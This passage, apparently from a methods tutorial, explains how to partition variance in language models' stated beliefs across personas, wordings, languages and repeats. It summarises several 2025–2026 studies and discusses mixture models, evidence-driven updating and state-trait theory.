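*A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* explains that separate estimates for each group apply only to the groups in the data, whereas a random-effects model can also predict new ones. The methods differ as follows for a new persona:

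| Method | What it can say | What it cannot say |
|---|---|---|
| Random effects | A likely range for its belief | Where in that range it falls |
| Separate intercepts | How a change of wording would move its answers, if the effect is the same for everyone | What it believes to begin with |
| Mundlak's equation | A likely range, given its attributes and its share of leading prompts | Anything reliable if its prompts came about in a different way |
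| Clustered standard errors | The average for the population it belongs to | How far it is from that average |
| Mixed logit | A likely range for its choices between options | How likely it thinks the outcome is overall |

Random effects give a useful range only when the study has enough personas. With the pilot study's figures and ten personas, the 95% range for a new persona's average is 66 plus or minus 36 points. The margin would be 53 points with four personas and 31 with forty. Persona attributes can also narrow the range. In the example with leading phrases, knowing that a new persona is an employer reduces the margin from about 37 points to 21.

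These ranges also assume that the new persona comes from the same population as the old ones. A study of shopkeepers, nurses and plumbers gives no basis for predicting how the model would answer as a pirate. The same assumption applies when the groups are language models. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much its results depended on which of six language models answered, but limited its conclusions to those six.

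## Where the variation has been found to lie

The variance components given so far for the minimum-wage claim were invented. Several recent studies have estimated real ones, and the persona share was 1.6% in one and 73% in another. Both figures are correct, but they describe different kinds of persona and are percentages of different totals. Most of the studies also measured something other than belief in a claim, such as ratings of words or decisions about complaints.

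### Differences between models

Kriegmair and Wulff studied 74.9 million word ratings from ten models. On average across the 14 qualities rated, 17% of the variance was specific to the combination of model and word. This share was 23% for how exciting a word seemed and 10% for how strongly it evoked taste. For morality, a substantial part of the variance came from some models giving higher ratings across the board.

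Kriegmair and Wulff also tested whether a model's quirks form a pattern. They used each model's deviations on 13 qualities to predict its deviations on the remaining one. These predictions explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much variance as predictions from another model's deviations, so the quirks do seem specific to the model. But the study used a single wording for each quality. If a model responds unusually to that wording for certain words, it will do so on every repeat, and the analysis will count this as individuality.

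Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, found a much smaller model share, with an intraclass correlation of 0.026. Twelve models gave yes-or-no verdicts on 63 items (pieces of code, forum comments and meals). Each item came either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts that were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split. Temkit analysed how much this history changed each model's answers, and the average change was about five percentage points.

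Using the change as the outcome removes most of the differences between models before the analysis starts. Suppose one model answers "no" to an item 80% of the time in a fresh conversation and 85% after a run of "no" verdicts, while another goes from 20% to 25%. The two models are 60 points apart, but both score 5. An analysis of the raw verdicts would probably have attributed a larger share of the variation to the choice of model.

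The intraclass correlation for items was also small, at 0.066. Temkit calculates that, with about 133 scores per item, this correlation reduced the study's effective sample size from 8,387 scores to about 870.

### The language of the prompt

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of changing the model with the effect of changing the language. Eleven models wrote about 14 topics, such as immigration and public transport, in 16 languages. For each topic in each language, each model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the passages for and against, then used it to find where the neutral passages fell between them. This *neutral point* shows whether a model's neutral writing is closer to its own arguments for the position or against it.

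| Source | Share of all variance | Share of systematic variance |
|---|---|---|
| Language, including its interaction with topic | 7.4% | 62% |
| Topic | 3.1% | 26% |
| Model, including all its interactions | 1.4% | 12% |
| Passages within one combination | 88% | left out |

On either scale, language explains about five times as much variance as the choice of model. Nearly all of the language effect is an interaction between language and topic. Each language's general lean across topics accounts for only 1.0% of all variance, so a single correction for Greek, for example, would not work on every topic. The pattern was similar across models, with the average results of ten correlating at 0.61 with those of the eleventh.

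Most of the variance (88%) was between passages written by the same model, on the same topic and in the same language. Little of it came from random sampling. When five of the models rewrote their neutral passages at temperature zero, the share of variance within each combination of model, topic and language fell only from 87.3% to 86.8%. The ten passages in each combination came from ten different prompts, which varied the genre, the aspect of the topic and the word that signalled neutrality. A report on the cost of public transport and an editorial on its safety are different requests, so the 88% doesn't measure sensitivity to wording alone. However, those three features explained only 6% of the variance within combinations.

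Some of the remaining variation is probably measurement error. For single passages, the classifier's scores correlated at 0.34 with human ratings, while two human raters' scores correlated at 0.64 with each other. Such error shrinks the shares for both language and model, so the ratio between them is more trustworthy than either share.

The language effect may also depend on the translation. Claude Opus 4.7 translated each phrase in the prompts only once, so the study could not compare translations. Amayuelas and colleagues estimated that replacing one signal word with a near-synonym moved the neutral point by 0.16 units, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model. The choice of translation would therefore have to matter considerably more than the choice of synonym to explain the whole language effect, but it could well explain part of it.

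### Personas implied by writing style

The 1.6% comes from *Same Facts, Different Remedy*. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrote 1,000 complaints about financial companies in 36 styles, each a combination of the customer's age, type of home area, education and social status. Another model, Jev, then estimated the probability that the customer should receive money, with the answer options in each of six orders, for a total of 432,000 estimates.

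Persona effects common to both models' rewrites accounted for 1.6% of the variation between versions of the same complaint, with an interval of roughly 1% to 2.5%. Personas' average effects across all complaints made up only 0.04 percentage points of this, and the rest was specific to particular complaints. Option order and chance accounted for 12%. The largest source, at 47%, was the choice of rewriting model. One model's versions of a complaint tended to get higher estimates than the other's in every style. The interval for the 47%, 42% to 52%, comes from resampling the complaints and doesn't account for the study's use of only two rewriting models. A third might have been much closer to one of them or much further from both.

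The study also changed the facts in some complaints, for example by adding a documented bank error. For Jev, the difference between strengthened and weakened facts was 75 times the largest gap between personas, so its output did depend on the text. For the two GPT models, which also made decisions, the difference was 49 and 387 times the largest persona gap.

Decisions can also be unstable even though persona accounts for only a small share of the variation. The proportion of customers who received money never differed by more than half a percentage point between groups. But two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. Some rewrites changed a relevant fact. When two other language models checked a sample, one flagged 3.3% of the rewrites and the other 11.7%. Leaving out the flagged rewrites reduced the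 disagreement by less than a tenth, so most of it seems to come from style and accidental wording.

### Personas stated outright

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) turned 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey into personas. Each prompt listed one respondent's country, nine facts such as age and education, and answers to 21 questions about values, such as how much the person cared about nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 other survey questions as that person. Suchecki and Florès used a regression to predict both the models' answers and the real people's answers from the 31 attributes.

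| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance predicted from the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Residual variance | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total variance | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Average share predicted | 19% | 70% | 73% |

The first three rows are in units of the variance of people's answers. The last row is the average of the shares for the 15 questions, so it differs slightly from the first row divided by the third.

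Real people with similar profiles disagree a great deal, while the models give similar profiles similar answers. Either model could be said to depend more on the persona. Changing the persona moves Gemini's answers further than GPT-5-mini's, but the persona accounts for a larger share of the variance in GPT-5-mini's answers because they vary less overall.

Residual variance also has a different meaning in each column. For people, it includes everything that the 31 attributes leave out. Gemini ran at temperature zero with one wording per question, so hardly anything except the persona could change its answer. Its residual variance of 0.255 must consist mostly of persona effects that the regression missed, such as the effects of unusual combinations of attributes. GPT-5-mini's answers did vary by chance. Suchecki and Florès asked it the same questions three times for 1,000 personas, and the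 variance between repeats was 12% of the human residual, or about 0.10. That is roughly two-thirds of GPT-5-mini's own residual.

The questions behind these averages differed widely. On whether obedience is among the most important things for children to learn, the variance predicted by the persona was 1.22 for both models, more than the total variance among people. On interest in politics, it was only 0.05 for GPT-5-mini, which answered "quite interested" for 89% of personas. The models also relied heavily on whichever attribute was closest in meaning to the question. On personal responsibility to reduce climate change, caring about nature contributed 62% of the predictable variance for GPT-5-mini and 25% for people, for whom country of residence was a better predictor.

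### Whether the persona matches the person

A model that changes its answers a lot between personas may still change them in the wrong way. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, used people's repeated answers to estimate how much variation there was for a model to get right. In one of their data sets, 2,058 people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. After subtracting the average answer to each question, the researchers attributed 6% of the remaining variance to a general tendency to answer high or low, 55% to lasting views on particular questions, and 39% to changes between the two occasions.

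A language model given a persona based on each person's other survey answers recovered about a tenth of the 55%. The person's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of it, so much more was predictable. Longer personas helped a little. In another data set, GPT-4.1's predictions explained 0.1% of the variance around the question averages with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with a full record of earlier surveys. In all four data sets that Ahn and colleagues studied, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the model's predictions.

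Training on people's answers made the predictions more varied without making them more accurate. The spread of GPT-4.1's predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the variance they explained in people's views on particular questions fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points. Suchecki and Florès found a similar mismatch. Their models' answers correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the people the personas were based on. Persona variance therefore measures how differently a model portrays different characters, not how much real restaurant owners and union organisers disagree.

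### Personas on a political questionnaire

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, tested far more personas, with 200,000 short descriptions such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach. Seven open models answered the Political Compass Test as each persona. The test has 62 statements and gives two scores from −10 to +10, one from economic left to right and one from libertarian to authoritarian. The paper reports distances between positions on these two scales, not shares of variance, but they allow a rough comparison of the effects of personas and wordings.

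For the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, personas were an average of 1.57 points from their centre. Rephrasing the prompt moved that centre by an average of 1.57 points, so wording mattered about as much as persona. For the largest Qwen model, the figures were 1.28 for personas and 0.35 for rephrasing.

The researchers then added a political label to every description. Adding "right-authoritarian" moved the smallest Llama model by 4.5 points on the economic axis and 3.7 on the social one. Without the label, its average persona was only 1.5 points from the centre. But adding "left-libertarian" moved the small Qwen model 2.8 points to the economic right, the opposite of the intended direction.

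Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the same test to eight models in 14 languages, sampling 300 combinations of prompt features such as phrasing, answer format and option order. To separate chance from the effect of the prompt without collecting repeats, they calculated the variance implied by the model's probabilities for the four answer options on each prompt. The average of these variances is the part of the total variance due to chance, and the variance between the prompts' expected scores is the part due to the prompt. The phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all considerably influenced the scores.

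Debevc and colleagues also worked out the test's hidden scoring rules. The economic statements carry more weight, so a model that answered at random would have a variance of 3.9 on the economic axis but 1.5 on the social axis. Its average score would be near the centre. A model with a central score and little variance across personas may therefore not be responding to the statements.

### Why the persona shares differ so much

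A survey prompt that lists someone's values gives the model a strong hint about how to answer many of the questions, whereas in the complaints study the model had to infer the customer's age or education from vocabulary and grammar. How explicit the prompt is matters a lot. When Bernardelle and colleagues added a label naming the ideology, the effect was several times larger with the same models and questionnaire.

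The tasks also called for different behaviour. Suchecki and Florès told the model to answer as the persona, so a large persona effect means the model followed the instruction. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, the persona was the customer and the model was an impartial assessor, so it should have ignored the customer's style and decided on the facts.

The rest of the difference arises because the studies divide by different totals. In the pilot study on the minimum wage, the variances were 225 for personas, 64 for wordings, 36 for their interaction and 225 for repeats. The table shows the persona share that different studies of the same model would report.

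| What varies in the study | Variance credited to personas | Total variance | Persona share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas, wordings and repeats | 225 | 550 | 41% |
| Personas and repeats, with one wording | 261 | 486 | 54% |
| Personas and wordings, without chance | 225 | 325 | 69% |
| Personas only | 261 | 261 | 100% |
| Personas, wordings and repeats, for many claims | 225 | 1,450 | 16% |

With one wording, the 64 disappears from the total. The interaction variance of 36 becomes part of the persona effect, because the data can't be used to separate them. The last row assumes that the claims' average probabilities have a standard deviation of 30 points, which adds 900 to the total. The model responds to personas in the same way in every row.

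The complaints study shows how large this effect can be with real data. If it had used only one rewriting model, the 47% of the variation due to the choice of rewriting model would have dropped out, leaving 53%. Each persona would have had a single rewrite of each complaint, so the 39% that could be either persona or accidental wording would have counted as persona. The persona share would have been (1.6 + 39) / 53, or 77%, even though the model and its decisions were the same. That is higher than the 73% for GPT-5-mini in the survey, where each persona had a single prompt and each question had a single wording.

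Ahn and colleagues removed the differences between questions before calculating their shares of the variation, but Kriegmair and Wulff kept the differences between words, which made up 32% of their total. Removing these makes the two studies more comparable and raises the share specific to a model and a word from 17% to 17 / 68, or about 25%. The matching figure for people is 55%. This suggests that differences between people are more specific to the question than differences between models, but the tasks were different, and rescaling can't correct for that.

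### Which results concern beliefs

Kriegmair and Wulff studied ratings, and a model that rates a word as unusually exciting hasn't accepted or rejected any claim. Temkit's verdicts and the complaint remedies are decisions, which depend on a threshold as well as on the model's beliefs. Amayuelas and colleagues measured how models write when asked to be neutral. The Political Compass Test combines answers about values and answers about how the world works into two scores. According to Debevc and colleagues, the answer to its statement about whether a free market needs restrictions on monopolies has no effect on either score.

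A few of the questions that Suchecki and Florès used are much closer to beliefs. On whether most people can be trusted, the persona predicted about seven times as much variance for Gemini (1.21) as for people (0.17). But on whether the political system gives people like the respondent a say, it predicted about the same variance for GPT-5-mini (0.19) as for people (0.20). So even among belief-like questions, the effect of personas depends on the question and the model.

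The choice of model also affected the average belief. When the models answered as the same 14,000 people, Gemini's answers expressed less trust than the people's own by 0.56 of a human standard deviation, and GPT-5-mini's expressed more by 0.49. The models' answers differed by about one standard deviation on whether immigrants make a country a better or worse place to live. Temkit's method would have removed gaps like these.

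The studies that asked models for probabilities or numerical estimates measured beliefs more directly, but they didn't vary the persona. None of the persona studies here separated the effect of the reasoning before an answer, which was large in Smolin and Wilder's experiment. None of them crossed personas with wordings and repeats for a single disputed claim, either. A researcher who wants to do so for a claim about the minimum wage can use these studies to decide which sources of variation to include, but she will need a pilot study to estimate how much each one contributes.

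## Telling one belief from several

In the pilot study on the minimum wage, the model's stated probabilities averaged 66%. At least four hypotheses would explain that average, and each predicts something different about the individual answers.

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Model that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| One belief with noise | Contexts differ only as much as repeats of one prompt would | logit *p* = *μ* |
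| One belief that responds to evidence | Answers move with the evidence in the context, equally for every persona | logit *p* = *μ* + *βE* |
| A continuous spread across personas | Persona averages fill the whole range, with most of them near the middle | logit *p* = *μ* + *u*ᵢ |
| A few distinct beliefs | Persona averages gather around a few values, with gaps in between | logit *p* = *m*₁ or *m*₂, depending on the persona's group |

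*E* is how strongly the evidence in the context supports the claim, and is negative if the evidence is against it. The persona deviations *u*ᵢ come from a normal distribution, as before. More than one hypothesis can be true at once, since personas could start with different levels of belief in the claim and still respond to evidence.

Noise alone can make personas appear to disagree. If 40 personas each gave 20 yes-or-no answers and all had a true yes-rate of 66%, most of their observed rates would still be spread between 45% and 87%. The analyst therefore has to check whether adding terms for persona and wording improves the predictions. Often, though, answers vary too little between repeats for noise to explain much of the difference between personas. Noise can't explain any of it if each persona gives the same answer every time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions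 They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when 100 combinations of a persona and an opinion question were each repeated 50 times, the model gave the same answer every time in 57 of them.

### Two populations with the same average

In the pilot study, the persona averages have a standard deviation of 15 points around 66%. If they follow a normal curve, about 82% of personas are within 20 points of the average. Now imagine a model for which 35% of personas have a yes-rate of 12% and the other 65% have a yes-rate of 95%. The average is

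0.35 × 12 + 0.65 × 95 = 66%

but no persona is anywhere near it. Someone who guesses 66% for a new persona will typically be wrong by about 10 points in the pilot population. In the divided population, the same guess is always wrong by either 29 or 54 points.

An ordinary random-effects model would not show that the population is divided. It would estimate a mean of about 1.2 logits and a standard deviation of about 2.4, which imply an average yes-rate of about 67%. That average is nearly right, but the estimates also imply that about a third of personas have yes-rates between 30% and 80%, when none do. A researcher can ignore the shape of the distribution when estimating only the population-level belief, but not when describing the personas.

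### Fitting a mixture

A *mixture model* assumes that each persona belongs to one of a few groups, and estimates the size and belief of each group at the same time. With two groups, the probability that a persona answers "yes" *y* times out of *n* is

Pr(*y*) = *π* Bin(*y*; *n*, *p*₁) + (1 − *π*) Bin(*y*; *n*, *p*₂)

where *π* is the share of personas in group 1, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the groups' yes-rates, and Bin is the binomial probability. Nobody has to label the personas in advance. Suppose a persona from the divided population says "yes" twice in five answers. That happens about 10% of the time in the 12% group and 0.1% of the time in the 95% group. After allowing for the sizes of the groups, the persona has a 98% chance of belonging to the 12% group.

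A persona in either group would have less than a one in 300,000 chance of saying "yes" 12 times out of 20. If some personas do this, the groups are less uniform than the equation assumes, and the analyst can add a normal spread within each group. If many do, the personas may not form distinct groups.

Analysts often choose the number of groups with the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. BIC can favour several groups when there is only one. *OSPD* (2026) fits one normal curve and then two to a model's uncertainty about each piece of its reply. BIC favoured two curves by 842 points for role-playing dialogue, but also by 127 for mathematics and 53 for ordinary chat. Uncertainty can't go below zero, so its distribution is probably lopsided, and two normal curves will fit a lopsided distribution better than one, even if the distribution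 has only one peak. The same problem can arise with yes-rates near 0 or 100%.

Looking for the gap between the groups is more convincing. If the divided population followed the normal curve described above, about a third of its personas would say "yes" between 6 and 15 times out of 20. With two real groups, only about 1% would. Finding none of ten personas in that middle range would be strong evidence against the normal curve, because it would happen only about 2% of the time under that curve. With three personas, it would happen 30% of the time. Groups that are closer together are much harder to detect. Two equally large groups with the same normal spread produce two peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart.

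### Two peaks without two beliefs

Even a clear gap in the yes-rates might not reflect a gap in beliefs. In Smolin and Wilder's equation, a slope of 5 would turn beliefs of 40% and 64% into yes-rates of 12% and 95%. A smooth spread of moderate beliefs could then produce yes-rates clustered near 0% and 100%, because the model switches sharply from "no" to "yes".

Models are also bad at producing a target mix of answers. In another test from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, the model was supposed to answer 5 70% of the time and 4 the other 30%, but it gave the same answer all 200 times. Similarly, a model that estimates that three-quarters of restaurant owners accept the minimum-wage claim may say "yes" nearly every time it plays a restaurant owner.

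Asking for probabilities avoids the switch between yes and no, but models also tend to give extreme ratings. When models rated urban scenes in *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (2026), 77.8% of their ratings under a persona were at the negative or positive end of the scale, compared with 65–66% without a persona and 35.3% for people. Most of the errors were off by only one step on the scale, so the models had usually understood the scene.

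A researcher who finds two groups of personas should check that the groups appear in stated probabilities as well as yes-rates, and in a fresh sample of personas. If the personas split into the same two groups on factual anchor questions, the split probably reflects a habit of answering rather than a difference in belief. If the groups turn out to be employers and employees, a fixed effect for employer status describes them better than a mixture does.

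When the answer to a question is a quantity, a mixture can also describe a single uncertain believer. Chen, Farokhi and colleagues (2025), in *Using Gaussian Mixtures to Model Evolving Multi-Modal Beliefs Across Social Media*, use mixtures of normal curves to model opinions with several peaks. For example, a person might hold one belief with two peaks, thinking that a wage rise will eliminate either almost no jobs or several thousand, depending on which economists are right.

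### A belief that responds to evidence

A believer who is 66% sure of a claim gives it odds of about 1.9 to 1. Suppose the context includes a study whose results are three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds triple and the probability rises to 85%. An equally strong opposing study would instead lower it from 66% to 39%. If 58% of contexts contain the supporting study and 42% the opposing one, the average is again 66%. A mixture model would find two groups here too, although there is only one belief, reasonably updated on different evidence.

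The researcher cannot separate these cases with any histogram, so she has to control the evidence. She can give each persona, in separate conversations and with neutral wording, an article that supports the claim, one that opposes it and an equally long one about something else. If a single belief is responding to evidence, the two relevant articles should move the logit in opposite directions, each article's effect should be the same for every persona, and the irrelevant article should have no effect. Changing the persona should not move the logit either, unless it changes what the model takes the question to mean. "You own a small restaurant", for example, is not evidence about whether minimum wages reduce employment.

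Evidence can build up gradually and still produce a sudden change in the answers. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave small models up to 128 examples of someone answering questions in character, for instance as a narcissist, and then asked a new question. They modelled the log-odds of an answer in character as

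*b* + *γN*^(1−*α*)

where *N* is the number of examples, *b* is the starting point, *γ* is the weight of the evidence, and *α* makes each extra example count for less. In a fuller version that also covered direct changes to the models' internal activity, the predictions correlated at 0.98 with the models' probabilities on data held out from the fit.

If *b* is −4, *γ* is 1 and *α* is 0.5, the probability is 12% after four examples, 50% after 16 and 95% after 49. A study that used only very short and very long contexts would find two groups, while one that varied the length in small steps would find a smooth S-shaped curve. However, the examples in this experiment are evidence about which character to play, not about whether any claim is true. The equation may describe how a model moves between a few distinct characters as the context grows, which combines two of the four hypotheses.

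### What long contexts do to answers

Geng and colleagues found that debates changed GPT-5's stated beliefs 54.7% of the time. They also tested whether reading changes a model's stated positions. Six models answered 51 survey questions on political issues such as gun control, read up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure, and answered the questions again. Grok 4 changed its stated position most often, 27.2% of the time, and GPT-5 changed its stated position 13.5% of the time.

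The rate at which answers change after a model reads a text is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have changed anyway. If a model answers "yes" 60% of the time in a fixed context, two of its answers will differ 48% of the time. The direction of the changes is better evidence that the text had an effect, because the models generally moved towards its political position and random variation would not favour that direction.

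The researchers also tested whether the models' actions changed. They gave each model a task and a set of possible actions, each implying a position, as booking a vegan restaurant implies some support for veganism. Another model judged which position the chosen action reflected. After debates, GPT-5's actions changed 40.6% of the time. Grok 4's changed 23.3% of the time after reading, close to the rate for its stated beliefs. But Claude 4 Sonnet's actions changed more often after debates (40.0%) than its stated beliefs did (24.9%), so neither measure can replace the other.

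To find out whether the models were responding to evidence, Geng and colleagues hid the sentences most closely related to each question. This didn't consistently reduce the shift. With up to 200 sentences hidden, Grok 4 still changed position at least 83% of the time on a selected set of topics after reading conservative texts. The researchers conclude that the general framing of the text matters more than specific information. That counts against a belief that responds only to evidence, but not decisively, because 200 sentences are a small part of a book and the sentences closest in meaning to a question may not be the ones that make the argument.

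Later experiments by Temkit had similar results. In a one-sided history, 90% of the earlier verdicts were the same, but they concerned other items and so held little evidence about the next one. They still shifted the next verdict, and the shift was no larger after 50 verdicts than after five, whereas evidence should accumulate.

Newer models also differ widely from one another. *ContextEcho* (2026) measures how far a model drifts from its usual persona during long coding sessions. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 drifted most, Claude Fable 5.1 drifted less and GPT-6 hardly drifted. These results concern manner rather than belief, but they are a reason not to assume that the 2025 figures hold for current models.

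### People vary with the situation too

Psychologists have argued for decades over a similar problem. A person may be talkative at dinner and silent in a meeting, so is there any such thing as being talkative? *Latent state-trait theory* divides a measurement of person *u* in situation *c* into three parts:

*y* = *τ*ᵤ + *σ*ᵤ꜀ + *ε*ᵤ꜀

The *trait* *τ* is the person's stable level, the *state* *σ* is the deviation in that situation, and *ε* is measurement error. William Fleeson proposed treating a trait as a distribution of momentary states, an idea that grew into Whole Trait Theory. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) summarises this research as showing that one person's behaviour varies more between situations than people vary from one another.

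*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) estimated the shares from three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users, with each user's posts taken from different forums. GPT-4o scored every post on 26 traits, values and attitudes, using two methods to extract features from the text. With users as the groups, the average intraclass correlation was 0.26 for one method and 0.28 for the other, so about a quarter of the variance was between people.

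The remaining three-quarters combines state with measurement error, and the error may be large. The two methods' scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average. Harry and colleagues argue that noise can't explain the result because the intraclass correlations were similar for all 26 scales and both methods. The similarity shows that the scoring was consistent, but a scoring model that is equally unreliable on every scale would also produce it.

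A trait can be stable even when its intraclass correlation is low. If the correlation is 0.27 for single posts, the average of 30 posts per person would correlate at about 0.92 with the average of another 30 by the same people. One post is weak evidence about a person, but the person's average is stable. The same reasoning applies if we treat a language model as the person and contexts as the situations. The model's answers can vary widely around a stable average, and on Fleeson's view they can still reflect a single trait. It would be odd to require more consistency from a model before crediting it with one belief than psychologists require from people before crediting them with one personality.

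Researchers can put a model, unlike a person, in exactly the same situation twice, which lets them separate state from error. The human figure of 0.27 is not a benchmark for the persona share in the pilot study, because the human data are grouped by person and the pilot data by the characters that a single model plays.

In *PTCBench*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to the personalities of language models. They gave a standard personality questionnaire to four models and two agent systems in 12 contexts. Six were places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six were life events, such as marriage or losing a job. They also varied the personality that the model was told to have, using 244 settings, including no assigned personality, and collected 39,240 records.

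The scores hardly varied over five trials with no context, so noise can't explain the changes that followed. Divorce and unemployment caused some of the largest changes. One agent system, AutoGen, lost nearly 20 points of conscientiousness in several places, on a scale with a maximum of 60. Yu and colleagues report much smaller average effects of place for the models (coefficients of 0.02–0.08) than for people (0.32–0.80). That comparison should be treated with caution, because some trait scores for the same models moved by as much as ten points.

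These are average shifts, which don't show how the variance divides between trait and state. A crossed model could estimate both, because the data are laid out as settings by contexts. Some of the shifts may also be sensible responses to evidence. A language model told that it has just lost its job has a reason to describe itself as more anxious, as a person would.

Harry and Feng found that simulated people with fixed personas behaved almost the same in every situation, unlike the real people they represented. But a persona's effect can depend on context. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, used the same personality prompts in four kinds of dialogue and found a clearer contrast between high and low levels of a trait in small talk than in a negotiation. A belief study can look for the same pattern by estimating the interaction between persona and context.

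### Training a belief and prompting one

A prompt sets up a character for one conversation, whereas training changes the weights that every conversation shares. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They trained a separate version of each of ten open models on each of six beliefs about the self, such as being incapable or being capable. Each version was trained on about 340 immediate reactions that someone with that belief might have to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions almost never named the belief.

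The test was a questionnaire that offered six replies to each situation, one for each belief. It covered kinds of response that the training had not, such as how someone explains an event or what they do next. Training raised the share of replies that matched the belief from 16.7% to between 31% and 41%, a gain of 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points. Stating the belief in the prompt instead raised the share by 6.7 to 21.4 points with the most effective of five prompts.

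The training also changed behaviour on unrelated tasks. Wu and colleagues tested factual questions that both the "incapable" and "capable" versions of a model could answer correctly. When "I don't know" was an option, the "incapable" version chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the "capable" version. Prompts reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model, so the effect on actions doesn't require training.

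Trained beliefs carried over to other roles. Training used an instruction to be an ordinary person talking to a counsellor, and 44–88% of the shift remained under a standard assistant instruction or none. In a mixed model, a shift that appears in every role is a change in the overall mean *μ*, while a prompted belief is one persona's deviation *u*ᵢ. The trained beliefs were partly each, since the shift persisted in other roles but was smaller.

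The effect of a prompted belief also almost disappeared when the analysis controlled for how closely each reply resembled the training text or the persona description, while the effect of a trained belief remained. The prompted models may mostly have chosen replies that sounded like their instructions. None of this concerned claims about the world, and even the trained models chose the matching reply less than half the time. But it would be easy to apply the method to beliefs about the minimum wage by training a model on an owner's reactions to business news and then asking the default assistant about jobs.

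### What a character would say

A model that outputs "yes" when prompted as a restaurant owner may only be predicting what an owner would say. If all the persona answers are predictions of this kind, the spread across personas reflects a single body of knowledge about how people differ.

*Speak vs. Know* (2026) separates two measurements that help to test this, the distribution of answers a model gives as a member of a group and the percentages it estimates when asked how the group would answer. The estimated percentages were closer to real survey results. For the minimum wage, a researcher could ask the default assistant what percentage of restaurant owners and of union organisers would accept the claim. If its estimates closely matched the personas' own yes-rates of 75% and 20%, the persona prompts would have revealed little beyond what the assistant could already predict about each group.

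One reply to the sceptic is that beliefs guide actions as well as words, so a persona's decisions should follow from its stated beliefs. A researcher could check this by running the tests by Yamin and colleagues separately for each persona. For example, each persona could advise a job centre on how many extra staff to hire before a wage rise, when hiring too many and too few are equally costly. If the owner gives the same advice as the default assistant, the owner's stated 75% didn't guide its decision.

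*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) uses a similar design to compare models' predictions of how a character will act in the Trust Game with how the models act when they play that character. The Trust Game is an economic experiment about trusting and repaying a partner.

Passing such a test doesn't fully answer the objection, because a model playing a role can act in character as well as speak in character. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 gambled very differently when it played poor and wealthy people. The differences exceeded four standard deviations on a risk-taking score, which is enormous by the standards of psychology. The paper concedes that the model may have been completing a stereotype. Consistent actions show that the role affects more than one sentence, but not that the model has adopted the character's view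 of the world.

Challenging the belief is more revealing. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* trained Llama 3.3 70B separately for each of 15 historical figures, using 300 answers in that figure's voice. After the model asserted something false that the figure would have believed, it was asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model stood by the false claim only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims that the figure would also have accepted. It often backed down while staying in character. When a later question depended on the false claim, the model reasoned from it 34.5% of the time.

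A deeper method of character training raised these figures to 62% for standing by the claim and 70% for reasoning from it. The reply to the sceptic can therefore succeed, depending on how the persona was created. A one-line instruction to be a restaurant owner is a much weaker intervention than the training that produced the 14%, so we can't assume its 75% would hold when the persona is challenged. Results on the minimum wage are also harder to interpret, because experts disagree about it and backing down might be reasonable. The default assistant should face the same challenge for comparison.

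### From patterns to conclusions

A researcher needs enough personas, wordings and repeats to tell the patterns in the table apart. With only a handful of personas, the researcher can report how each one answered but can't say which of the last three hypotheses is true of personas in general.

| Pattern in the data | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Contexts differ no more than repeats do, and the study could have detected a difference that matters | One belief with noise, over the contexts tested |
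| Relevant evidence moves every persona's logit by a similar amount; irrelevant text and changes of persona do nothing | One belief that responds to evidence |
| Answers shift just as much after irrelevant text, or when the evidence is missing | The answers depend on context for reasons other than evidence; report them by context |
| Persona averages fill the range, and a normal curve predicts personas left out of the analysis | A continuous spread; report its mean and standard deviation |
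| Persona averages form separate groups in both yes-rates and probabilities, and again with new personas and the same evidence | A few distinct elicited beliefs; report the size and average of each group |
| Groups appear in yes-rates but not in stated probabilities | Sharp switching between "yes" and "no"; no conclusion about separate beliefs |
| The same groups appear on unrelated factual questions | A habit of answering |
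| The default assistant's forecasts for each group match the personas' answers, and the personas' decisions match the assistant's own | Knowledge of what such people would say |
| A persona's decisions match its stated belief, but it gives the belief up when challenged and the default assistant does not | A consistent portrayal of a character |
| A belief persists in other roles, withstands a challenge and guides decisions | A belief that the model holds beyond one role, in the functional sense |

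## Reporting the result, and how evaluations report now

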